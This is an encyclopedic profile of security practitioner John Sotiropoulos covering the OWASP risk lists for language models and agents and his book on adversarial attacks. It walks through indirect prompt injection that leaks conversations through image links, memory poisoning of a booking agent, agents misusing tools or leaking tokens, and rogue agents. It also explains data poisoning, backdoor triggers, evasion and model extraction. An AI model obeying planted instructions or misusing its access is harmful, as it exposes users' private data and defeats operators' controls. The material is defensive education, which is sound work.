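# John Sotiropoulos on adversarial attacks against AI and the security of AI agents

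## His career and the OWASP risk lists for language models, 2023 to 2026

John Sotiropoulos is a security practitioner based in Britain who works to protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems from attack. He founded the firm Deep Cyber, wrote a 2024 book on attacks against AI, and holds several posts in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. He has also written guidance on AI security for the British government. Most of his public work since 2023 is about large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about agents, in which a language model plans steps and acts through tools.

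He came to AI security from software development, and a 2025 conference biography from OWASP lists earlier jobs as developer, chief technology officer, vice-president of engineering and chief architect. In August 2023 he was a senior security architect at Kainos, a British IT services company. By June 2025, when he appeared in Kainos' *Beyond Boundaries S1 E5* (2025), he was the company's head of AI security. He seems to have moved to Deep Cyber around the turn of the year. An OWASP release of December 2025 still gave Kainos as his employer, but on 21 January 2026 he gave the talk *Agentic AI* (2026) as Deep Cyber's founder at a centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

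In 2023, Sotiropoulos belonged to the core team of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software built on language models. The 2025 biography calls him a co-lead of that list, and in *Agentic Security* (2026), his slides for the NIST talk, he calls himself its "founding co-lead". His current OWASP biography, *John Sotiropoulos*, lists him as co-lead of the Agentic Security Initiative, which writes guidance on agents, and as chair of its top ten for agents. It also lists him as a board director of the GenAI Security Project, the larger body that grew out of the LLM list.

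### What a top ten is for

OWASP became known for its list of the ten main risks in web applications, and has since used the same format for other fields. Each entry has a definition, examples, attack scenarios and preventive measures. OWASP writes the lists for developers and security staff who need to know where to look first. Sotiropoulos thought the LLM list would also help managers, and called it a "useful compass" for them in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*.

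AI needed its own list because attacks on it work differently. An ordinary software attack usually exploits a programmer's mistake, such as failing to check the length of an input or letting text from a web form reach a database as a command. Correcting the code fixes the problem. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail, leak information or misbehave through its data, its model or its inputs. It can succeed even when all the code runs as intended.

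In his NIST slides, Sotiropoulos lists data theft, phishing and ransomware under traditional security. For older machine learning, he lists poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from), evasion (altering an input slightly so that the model misjudges it) and the extraction of models and data. For language models, he lists prompt injection, made-up answers and too much freedom to act. The newer threats add to the older ones, so a hospital with a chatbot still has to worry about ransomware.

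In 2023, Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue security teams use to track known flaws, would have to evolve because many attacks on language models use plain language instead of a programming language.

### From the first list to the 2025 edition

Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, started the LLM list as a weekend project in the spring of 2023. He had found plenty of research on AI security in general but very little organised work on LLMs. As he recalls in O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he used ChatGPT to summarise the papers he found, gave it some entries from the web list as examples, and had it generate a draft in the same format. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, one of OWASP's founders. OWASP approved the project in May and published version 1.0 on 1 August. In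 the October revision, OWASP (2023) described a group of nearly 500 experts, over 125 of them active contributors, who wrote up 43 candidate threats and cut them to ten through several rounds of voting.

Sotiropoulos told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection came top because "you will face it regardless of what model you use", whereas insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications that have plugins. This orders weaknesses by how many applications have them, not by how often attackers exploit them or how much harm the attacks do.

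The ten entries changed, although he and Wilson had both expected them to stay the same. The table traces each entry in the 2025 edition, which OWASP published in November 2024, back to 2023 and forward to August 2026. The 2025 order comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, and the 2026 order comes from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

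| Entry in the 2025 edition | In brief | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model takes stray text as an instruction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Private or proprietary data turns up in answers | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Third-party models, data or components are unsafe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampered data plants errors, biases or backdoors | 3 (training data only) | 4 | 5 |
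| Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output unchecked | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | The system can do more than its task requires | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| System prompt leakage | The operator's standing instructions get out, sometimes with secrets in them | none | 7 | 8 (as hidden context exposure) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical index that a system searches for documents | none | 8 | 9 |
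| Misinformation | False but credible output misleads people | 9 (as overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service | 4 (as denial of service) | 10 | 6 |

The 2025 list dropped the separate entries for insecure plugin design and model theft, which had ranked seventh and tenth in 2023. Its two new entries responded to problems in practice. Businesses had adopted retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application looks up documents and adds them to what the model reads, and they wanted guidance on securing the index behind it. Developers had also assumed that nobody could extract a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, until OWASP (2024) pointed to recent incidents in which system prompts had leaked. Supply chain risk moved up the list for a similar reason. Wilson told Infosecurity Magazine that this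 risk, now "a dumpster fire of epic proportions", had been mostly theoretical at the time of the first list.

Little of this can be tied to Sotiropoulos in particular. The 2023 edition lists him by name and employer among the core team and contributors, but doesn't link him to an entry. Wilson and Ads Dawson signed the leaders' letter in the 2025 edition, and OWASP's announcement of that edition called Scott Clinton project co-lead. Sotiropoulos and Wilson (2023) gave the clearest account of his role in *Safeguard your Gen AI journey with the OWASP Top 10*, published in the month of the first release. They wrote that Wilson led the project and that Sotiropoulos was in the core team "providing expertise and governance". A bookseller's biography, Alibris' *John Sotiropoulos*, adds that he led the work of aligning the list with other standards. He describes himself as "founding co-lead", which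 may be fair given that work, but the wording he and Wilson published in 2023 is the better guide.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection has held first place in every edition. The term covers any text that a language model takes as an instruction although its operator did not intend it to. In a direct injection the user types that text, for instance by telling a support chatbot to forget its previous instructions and look up private records. In an indirect injection somebody else plants the text in material that the model will read later, and the user is the victim. OWASP's example of a web page summary shows how little the victim has to do:

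1. A user who has been discussing something private with an assistant asks it to summarise a web page.
2. The application fetches the page and puts its text in front of the model, together with the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's request.
3. The page contains a sentence from an attacker, perhaps in white letters on a white background. It tells the model to disregard the request and insert an image whose web address contains a summary of the conversation.
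4. The model generates an answer with that image link in it.
5. The user's browser loads the image automatically. The request goes to the attacker's server, and the address carries the private conversation with it.

The user clicked on nothing suspicious, and no component broke down. Sotiropoulos used an email version in his NIST slides, in which an attacker's message sits in a thread, an employee asks Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the thread, and Copilot sends earlier emails and attachments out of the company. Rich Harang, a security researcher listed as a contributor to the 2023 edition, thinks indirect attacks matter more in practice than direct ones, though he calls this his opinion in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*. His view makes sense because an indirect attacker doesn't need access to the chatbot, as a direct attacker does, but only a place to leave some text.

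Injection can happen without an attacker. In the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) describes a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written by AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction asks a chatbot to improve a CV for that job and triggers the detection.

The weakness is in step 2, where everything reaches the model as one run of text and nothing reliably marks which words are instructions and which are only material to work on. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a command. Programmers dealt with it by using parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so the database never executes the data. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, another security company, that language models have no equivalent, and that every mitigation therefore "lowers probability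 without reaching zero". Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 he and his colleagues had thought prompt injection was like SQL injection, and that developers could largely avoid it with enough care, but that he now considers it unavoidable.

OWASP therefore recommends several layers of defense. Several of the seven measures in the 2025 edition aim to make a successful injection less likely. Developers are advised to give the model firm instructions about its role, filter its inputs and outputs, label outside content as untrusted, and specify an output format that ordinary code can check. OWASP also assumes that some injections will succeed, so it recommends least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access its task needs, and human approval of high-risk actions. Finally, it recommends regular attack simulations to test all these defenses.

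Some of these layers are much weaker than others. The 2025 edition's first measure is to write limits into the system prompt, but in the entry on system prompt leakage, OWASP tells developers to avoid relying on system prompts to control behaviour where possible, because an injection may override them. A layer's usefulness also depends on the attack. In the web page example, least privilege and human approval do almost nothing, because the leak needs no special access and no action that anyone would think to approve. An output check that blocks images from unknown addresses would stop the leak.

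Wilson judged in 2026 that attackers were improving their injection techniques faster than models were learning to detect them. This is an experienced practitioner's opinion, not a measurement.

### Excessive agency

Injection does more damage when the model can act. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets a bad output lead to a harmful action, whether the cause is an attack or a model error. It traces this weakness to surplus functions, permissions or autonomy, and one example in the 2025 edition has all three. An AI personal assistant needs to read a user's mailbox to summarise new messages, but the developer picks a ready-made extension that can also send mail. An attacker emails the user a message with a planted instruction, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it.

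The developer could have prevented this by choosing an extension that could only read mail, logging in to the mail service with read-only rights, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message. Limiting the sending rate would only have reduced the loss. OWASP also wants the mail service or database, not the model, to decide whether a request is allowed. None of these measures depends on the model recognising the attack, which is their advantage over a better-worded system prompt.

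Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with this approach. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system also restricts its ability to find and repair its own security gaps, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency". His objection has some merit against approval steps, which slow a system down and which people may come to approve without checking, but it is much weaker against removing a "send" function from a program whose only job is to read.

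### The 2026 edition and the charge of ranking opinion

The 2023 and 2025 lists are open to the obvious criticism that they rank opinion, since professionals vote on what worries them. Some of these professionals also have a commercial interest. The eleven sponsors that OWASP announced with the 2025 edition were largely security vendors, and Wilson has since become chief AI officer at one, Exabeam. OWASP's list for web applications had stronger evidence behind it, since its 2021 edition drew on data from over 40 partner organisations. The LLM group had no such data at the start, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks on the first list had been purely theoretical.

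The third edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026, allows a partial test. Wilson led it with Rock Lambros, who is also on the core team of the Agentic Security Initiative. Their project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems* that those incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' judgement for the rest. The leaders chose this split so that a single noisy year of data would not override the whole community.

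The votes and the incident record agreed on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth, but that fall is relative and does not mean developers can ignore the risk. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch whatever a model's output links to, which is how the conversation leaked in the web page example. The votes and the incident record differed most on misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, so it moved up from ninth to seventh.

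Prompt injection ranks first, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare or hard to carry out for profit, and only figures on blocked attempts could distinguish these explanations. The categories also overlap. An injection that leaks a conversation could count as injection, disclosure or improper output handling, and whoever files the report may see only the leak. For both reasons, the incident record is weak evidence against ranking prompt injection first, though it doesn't support that ranking either. The better argument for first place is still the one Sotiropoulos gave in 2023, that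 every application built on a language model is exposed to this risk.

Defenders of the lists can reply that they exist to raise awareness. Paganini (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*, reported that the first edition aimed to educate and raise awareness, and Wilson later judged it a "massive success" by that measure. This is a good defense of which risks are listed, because a developer who has never heard of indirect injection benefits from reading about it at any rank. It is a weaker defense of their order, because OWASP also presents the list as a guide to setting priorities, and a team that divided its budget by rank in 2025 would have put misinformation second to last.

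## The 2024 book on attacking and defending AI models

Sotiropoulos's *Adversarial AI Attacks, Mitigations, and Defense Strategies*, published by Packt in July 2024, is a practical guide of nearly 600 pages. He wrote it mainly for security professionals who know little about AI. It explains both poisoning and evasion at length, whereas the OWASP lists have one entry on poisoning and none on evasion.

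The book has 19 chapters in five parts. In the first part, the reader builds ImRecS, a small image recognition service, and trains it on a public set of photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. The next two parts cover attacks on a model during development and in use. The fourth part covers generative AI, and the last combines the defenses into a way of working.

In the third chapter, the reader protects ImRecS by ordinary means, such as scanning its code for known flaws, and then bypasses these protections with an adversarial attack. Sotiropoulos concludes that traditional security is "inadequate" against such attacks. He still relies on access controls and encryption to make poisoning harder, but neither stops someone from submitting a doctored photograph through the normal upload page.

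### Poisoning and tampering during development

The simplest poisoning attack in the book adds wrongly labelled images to the training set so that the model makes more mistakes. Sotiropoulos assumes that the attacker is an insider, or an intruder who has already gained access to the company's data. The attack is crude because a drop in accuracy may reveal it.

A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds a small pattern, say a yellow square in one corner, to some of the training images and labels them all "bird". The model learns to treat the square as strong evidence of a bird. It still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but the attacker can later make it classify any picture as a bird by adding the square. This is why the security site PostQuantum calls good accuracy on clean test data "weak evidence" that a model has no backdoor.

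Sotiropoulos also covers two subtler versions. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, and the attacker alters the images so slightly that a person can't see the change. In a hidden-trigger attack, the attacker alters images so that the network's internal representation of them resembles its representation of images with the yellow square. The square itself never appears in the training data.

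Sotiropoulos recommends defending against poisoning with least privilege, encryption, and hashing or signing the data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. He also recommends version control and lineage, a record of where data came from and how it changed. These measures let a team detect tampering and return to an earlier copy. They don't help if the data was already poisoned when it arrived, because the hash is computed from the poisoned file and will still match.

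Anomaly detection can help find poisoned samples, which often differ statistically from clean ones. An open textbook from eCampusOntario describes searching for such outliers in the data and in the network's internal features. Clean-label attacks are probably the hardest to find this way, because attackers design them to remove the visible differences.

An attacker can also change the model file instead of the data. Python developers often save models in a format called pickle, which can run code when somebody opens the file. Banning pickle doesn't solve the problem. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, has "Lambda layers" that let developers put small custom operations inside a model, and Sotiropoulos shows that an attacker can hide code in one regardless of the file format. A signature confirms who published the file and that nobody has changed it since, but a malicious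 publisher can sign a malicious model, so the team also needs to scan the file.

Sotiropoulos thinks an attacker will find it easier to poison a dataset and publish it for others to download than to break in. The same applies to ready-made models and software packages. His defenses include provenance records and a private repository from which developers install only packages the company has checked.

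The evidence that poisoning works is much stronger than the evidence that criminals use it. In a memo on data poisoning, INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, lists four prominent "real-world" cases. Two were demonstrations by researchers, one a 2018 study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin and the other on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection. The other two are Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, and the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites, and neither resembles the careful sabotage of a company's image classifier.

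### Evasion

An evasion attack changes a model's input without altering the model itself. In the book's scenario, the chief technology officer of ImRecS writes in a blog post that the company has switched to ResNet50, a public image model. Attackers who want to get pictures of planes past the service download the same model and prepare their images on their own computers.

They start with the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014:

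x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image as a list of numbers, x' is the altered image, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each number in the image, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The method uses only this direction, not the gradient's size, and moves every number by the same small amount, ε.

This example, which is not from the book, shows the effect. A linear classifier multiplies three features by the weights (2, −3, 1), adds a bias of −0.2, and labels the input "plane" if the score is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) scores 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.3, so it is labeled "plane". The attacker moves each feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). The new score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0 − 0.2 = −0.3, so the classifier no longer labels the input "plane".

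The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. The method also works on deep networks, which aren't linear, because they behave linearly enough when the input changes only slightly.

Sotiropoulos tried several attack methods on three pictures of planes, using a free library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular answer, in this case a type of bird. He tested patches separately, on a picture of a racing car.

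| Method | How it changes the image | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Moves every pixel once, by the same amount | One plane became a warplane and two became airships; targeted attacks failed |
| Basic iterative method | Takes several smaller steps | Similar results |
| Jacobian-based saliency map attack | Changes only the most influential pixels | Worked on all three planes, though some became a different bird from the one he chose |
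| Carlini and Wagner attack | Searches for the smallest change that gives the chosen answer | Subtle changes, but 30 minutes per attack on a powerful workstation |
| Projected gradient descent | Takes small steps within a fixed limit | Faster than the two methods above, but the default settings visibly distorted the images |
| Adversarial patch | Covers part of the image with a visible pattern | The car became a Siamese cat or a fox squirrel, and sometimes an airliner |

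He oddly counts the warplane as a success for the first method and the airships as failures, even though a service looking for planes would presumably still flag a warplane and might well miss an airship. With three planes and one model, the tests are useful for learning how the methods differ but don't measure how often each one works.

Patches matter because they also work on physical objects. An attacker can stick one on a road sign without touching the car's software, although designing it usually requires a model to practise on, as it did in his test. PostQuantum once used doctored stop signs as an example of a backdoor, but later corrected this because nobody had altered the model. The mistake would matter to a defender, because inspecting the training data can't reveal a sticker on a sign.

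Sotiropoulos recommends combining defenses that act during an attack, such as cleaning or rejecting suspicious inputs, with defenses that harden the model in advance. eCampusOntario's *Mitigating Evasion Attack* names three approaches that have remained effective. Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set, which usually reduces accuracy on normal images. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Formal verification proves that no change below a certain size can alter the answer, but it requires a great deal of computation for large networks.

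### Copying a model and recovering its data

An attacker who can't download the target model may be able to copy it. In model extraction, the attacker sends the service many inputs, records the answers, and trains another model on the pairs. If the linear classifier above returned its scores, an attacker could recover its bias and weights with four queries. For the input (0, 0, 0), it would return the bias, −0.2. For (1, 0, 0), it would return 1.8, which is the first weight plus the bias, and two more queries would reveal the other weights. Real networks take far more queries and the copy is only approximate, but it is often good enough for preparing evasion attacks.

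A company can slow the copying of its model by limiting queries and returning only the answer, without its score. It can also watermark the model by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, which may help prove theft but doesn't prevent it.

Other attacks try to extract information about the training data. Membership inference tests whether the data included a particular record. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to examples they were trained on, so an attacker can compare the model's confidence on that record with its confidence on similar records that weren't in the training data. If the model was trained on records from patients at an HIV clinic, finding that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Model inversion tries to reconstruct the data itself, for instance by adjusting a random image until a face recognition model identifies it as a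 certain person with high confidence. Sotiropoulos writes that inversion can be very precise when the attacker has access to the model's internals as well as its outputs.

The main mathematical defense is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

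Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

This ε measures privacy loss and is unrelated to the ε in the evasion formula. The smaller it is, the less anyone can learn about one person. Suppose an attacker starts out believing there is a 50% chance that somebody's record is in the data. With ε at 0.1, the result can raise that probability to 52.5% at most. With ε at 1 the limit is 73%, and with ε at 8 it is above 99.9%. Sotiropoulos writes that differential privacy makes it "virtually impossible" to infer an individual's data, but this is true only for small values of ε.

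The protection comes from random noise, which reduces accuracy. To publish a count of patients with this guarantee, a hospital can add noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the count will be off by about 10 on average, which hardly matters in a count of 10,000 patients but makes a count of 20 unreliable. Training a model privately also reduces its accuracy, and the loss tends to be greatest for rare groups. Sotiropoulos calls the method the "gold standard in privacy but also hard to adopt". According to eCampusOntario, it also offers little protection against model extraction.

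### Generative AI and the 250-document study

Chapters 11 and 12 explain generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes fake images and another tries to detect them, and show how attackers use GANs to make deepfakes. These chapters are the most dated part of the book because diffusion models had largely replaced GANs in image generation before it came out.

The next four chapters are about language models. The reader builds FoodieAI, a recipe chatbot that runs on ChatGPT, and attacks it with prompt injection and then with poisoning. The last of these chapters applies poisoning, copying and data recovery attacks to language models that anyone can download.

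Sotiropoulos points out that a company using a language model usually doesn't train or host it, which changes how poisoning works. An attacker who can't reach the supplier's training data can still poison the data the company adds, such as the documents its chatbot searches or the examples it uses for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task).

Later research made the supplier's own data look more exposed. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. But the number of poisoned documents needed barely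 changed, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

Anyone can put 250 documents on the web, but they won't necessarily end up in a training set. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and it is not known whether so few documents could plant something more harmful or work on the much larger models that companies now sell. Still, FoodieAI's owners cannot inspect ChatGPT's training data, and the defenses for the company's own documents do not reduce this risk.

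### From threat model to monitoring

The last three chapters are about choosing defenses and making sure people use them. Sotiropoulos calls his approach secure by design, meaning that a team considers risks and countermeasures while planning a system rather than at the end. He based it on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, and he treats security as one part of trustworthy AI.

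The first step is a threat model, a structured account of what needs protection, what could go wrong, and which defense addresses each threat. Sotiropoulos's example is a new version of FoodieAI in which a user photographs a dish, a recognition service identifies the ingredients, and the chatbot suggests recipes. He draws a trust boundary around the parts the company is responsible for. ChatGPT, the sites that supply models, and the external image database are outside it, and the team has to secure its communication with them.

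Two of Sotiropoulos's judgements seem too generous. A secure connection can still deliver a poisoned dataset, so the boundary works only together with the checks on incoming material that he describes elsewhere. He also says the system contains no personal data, although its users log in and send photographs from their phones.

MLSecOps turns the threat model into routine checks at each stage of a model's life. The sequence below combines checks from several chapters and follows the ingredient recogniser, which the team adapts from a public ResNet50 model:

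1. **Data intake.** The team records the source and version of each image set, restricts who can change it, and searches for outliers.
2. **Model intake.** An automated pipeline scans the downloaded model for malware and hidden code, then computes its hash and registers it.
3. **Development.** The pipeline checks software packages for known vulnerabilities, and developers install them from the private repository.
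4. **Testing.** The team attacks its own model with evasion methods and tests it for signs of poisoning.
5. **Deployment.** The pipeline compares the model's hash with the registered one, and a person approves the release.
6. **Monitoring.** The running service logs its queries and alerts staff to unusual patterns. Thousands of nearly identical images from one account could mean evasion or extraction.

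Sotiropoulos wants one tool to run all of this, and he favours the pipeline that developers already use to test and release software. The checks then run automatically on every release. Most of them need the model's file or its training data, so they suit the ingredient recogniser much better than the chatbot, whose model runs on OpenAI's servers.

The practices he described were not common. A year after the book appeared, Evans and Shorov (2025) wrote in *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* that security still lagged behind the pace of machine learning, and they offered their own guide to closing the gap.

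### Reception

Help Net Security called the book "a serious reference" in its review and thought the chapters on defense would be the most useful to security leaders. The review is favourable throughout and mostly describes the contents, so it gives little help in judging whether the advice works.

Packt's page shows an average of 4.9 stars from 13 ratings, all four or five stars. The group is small and self-selected, and one of the five-star reviewers mentions receiving a copy from Sotiropoulos. The most informative comment comes from a reader named Andy, who compares the book to an encyclopedia for a company's AI teams and warns that readers need a solid background in both AI design and security. That requirement fits poorly with Sotiropoulos's aim of reaching people who are new to AI.

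Several readers praise the hands-on approach, but some of the code in Packt's online edition doesn't run as printed. The function for the targeted version of the fast gradient sign method takes an input called "target_label", but the example passes "target_class". A later function has an unclosed bracket and a half-typed command. An experienced programmer would fix these errors in minutes, but a newcomer might not know whether the attack or the code had failed. The book's public code repository is probably the safer place to start.

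## The OWASP guidance on AI agents, 2025 to 2026

FoodieAI, the chatbot in Sotiropoulos's book, mostly answers questions, whereas an agent also acts and may remember the results for next time. OWASP's list for language models already had an entry on excessive agency, but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that they felt they had to "go deeper".

Their group, the Agentic Security Initiative, argued that an ordinary chatbot uses its tools within one session, while an agent keeps memories between sessions and can hand work to other agents. A planted instruction can therefore outlast the conversation it arrived in and reach systems the user never touched. This is a good reason for separate guidance on memory and on groups of agents, which the LLM list barely covered. The argument is less convincing for a threat like resource overload, which the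 group links to an existing entry, unbounded consumption.

### Threats and Mitigations

The initiative published its first guide, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025 and version 1.1 that December. The guide credits Sotiropoulos and Ron F. Del Rosario of SAP as co-leads. It also lists nearly 40 other contributors and doesn't link anyone to a particular passage, so its ideas are best credited to the group.

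The guidance starts from a reference architecture, a general plan of an agent's parts that a team can check one by one for security problems. An application passes a request to one or more language models, which decide what to do. The application then calls tools, either directly or by running a call that the model has written. It also has a store for long-term memory and documents it can search. A multi-agent system adds messages between agents and sometimes a coordinating agent.

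The group recommends that each organisation pick a threat modelling method that suits it, and offers six questions for finding the relevant threats. It chose not to impose a method. Established ones such as STRIDE and PASTA were developed around traditional software flaws and need extending for AI. The newer MAESTRO covers agents, but also older machine learning and application threats that the group wanted to leave to other guides. The group also worried that formal methods put newcomers off.

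| Question about the agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it work out its own steps? | Goal manipulation, misaligned behaviour, untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning, cascading hallucinations |
| Does it act through tools or other systems? | Tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, code attacks, protocol abuse, supply chain compromise |
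| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing |
| Does it need people to do its job? | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulation of users |
| Does it work with other agents? | Poisoned messages, human attacks on the group, rogue agents |

The questions are easy to use but don't narrow down the list of threats much. The group defines an agent as software that typically plans, remembers and uses tools, so most agents will get a yes to the first three questions and start with 11 of the 17 threats.

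The first version had 15 threats. Version 1.1 added the abuse of protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), and the compromise of an agent's supply chain. It still includes, by mistake, an older passage in which the group explains that it has not added a supply chain threat because the LLM list covers it.

### Memory poisoning

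An agent's memory is information that the application stores and later includes in the model's input. In the guide's example, an attacker repeatedly tells a travel booking agent that chartered flights are free, until the agent stores this as a pricing rule. The attacker can then request a charter without injecting anything more. The application retrieves the rule, the model treats it as fact, and the agent books the flight without payment.

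The group recommends scanning new memories before the agent stores them, recording where each one came from, separating users' sessions, and keeping snapshots so that staff can restore a clean copy. All of these have limits. A scanner may well pass "charter flights are free this month" because it looks like an ordinary promotion. Separating users protects the other customers, but it doesn't protect the travel company from someone who poisons and exploits a single account's memory. Restoring a snapshot works only if somebody notices the problem and can tell when it began, and it deletes everything useful the agent has stored since the snapshot.

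A simpler defense in this case is to keep prices out of memory. The agent can read the fare from the booking system, and the payment service can refuse to confirm an unpaid flight. This works for any fact with an official record elsewhere, but not for a customer's preferences, which may exist only in the agent's memory.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into misusing its access by someone who has less access than it does. Suppose an agent can run any query on a company database, and an employee who is allowed to see only their own records asks it for everyone's salaries. If the database checks only the agent's rights, it will return the salaries.

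In his NIST talk, Sotiropoulos gave an example with two agents. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, where the company keeps its code. While handing over a task, the assistant leaks the token to a coordinating agent that should have little access. An attacker then sends the coordinating agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private code repository public.

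The main defense is least privilege, applied to each request, with the database or code host checking the user's rights instead of the agent's. The group also wants credentials to expire quickly and agents not to pass privileges to each other unless a predefined workflow allows it. The measures are sound, but companies may struggle to apply them, since Sotiropoulos described identity and trust models for agents as "emerging but immature".

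They also don't stop an agent from combining several permitted actions into a harmful one, for instance by retrieving sensitive data with one tool and putting it in a message that an outsider can read. And checking the user's rights doesn't help when the user is the victim, as in the EchoLeak case below.

### False information that spreads between agents

In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes another's input, and the second agent often has no independent way to check it. The guide describes an agent that misreads a suspicious financial transaction as legitimate. Later agents accept that judgement and act on it, and the error passes through the whole workflow. The group calls this a cascading hallucination. It can start with a false statement planted by an attacker or with an ordinary model error.

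At NIST, Sotiropoulos gave the example of a cyber defense system in which one agent misclassifies harmless traffic as a coordinated attack. The others accept the alert, and together they shut down services and isolate networks, so the company's own defenses cause an outage.

The group recommends signing messages, checking important claims against other sources, and requiring several agents to agree before a risky action. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but an honest agent can sign a false statement. Agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes. Suppose each of three agents wrongly clears a fraudulent payment one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will clear it one time in a thousand. If the second and third rely on the first one's report, the rate stays at one in ten.

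People could check the claims instead, but the group concedes that human review doesn't scale easily. In its expenses system example, an attacker triggers thousands of minor approval requests until tired reviewers approve a large fraudulent one. Limits on how fast agents can act and how far their actions reach may be more dependable, because they contain the damage whatever caused it. But in the cyber defense example, these limits would also slow the response to a real attack.

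### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published the final Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). The launch post names Sotiropoulos as chair and Keren Katz of the security company Tenable as co-lead, while the press release (OWASP, 2025) calls both co-leads. More than 100 people contributed to the list.

The table gives the final names, some of which differ from the release candidate's. The short descriptions follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the incidents are the ones Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario named at the launch.

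| Entry | In brief | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Attackers exploit inherited or delegated access | none |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Third-party tools, agents or updates are unsafe | GitHub MCP exploit |
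| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody intended | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False stored material distorts later decisions | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge or alter agents' messages | none |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | none |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Users approve harm because they trust the agent | none |
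| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks". That claim is too strong for the four entries without an incident, which Sotiropoulos illustrated with scenarios at NIST. Two of those four, ASI07 and ASI08, are the most specific to groups of agents.

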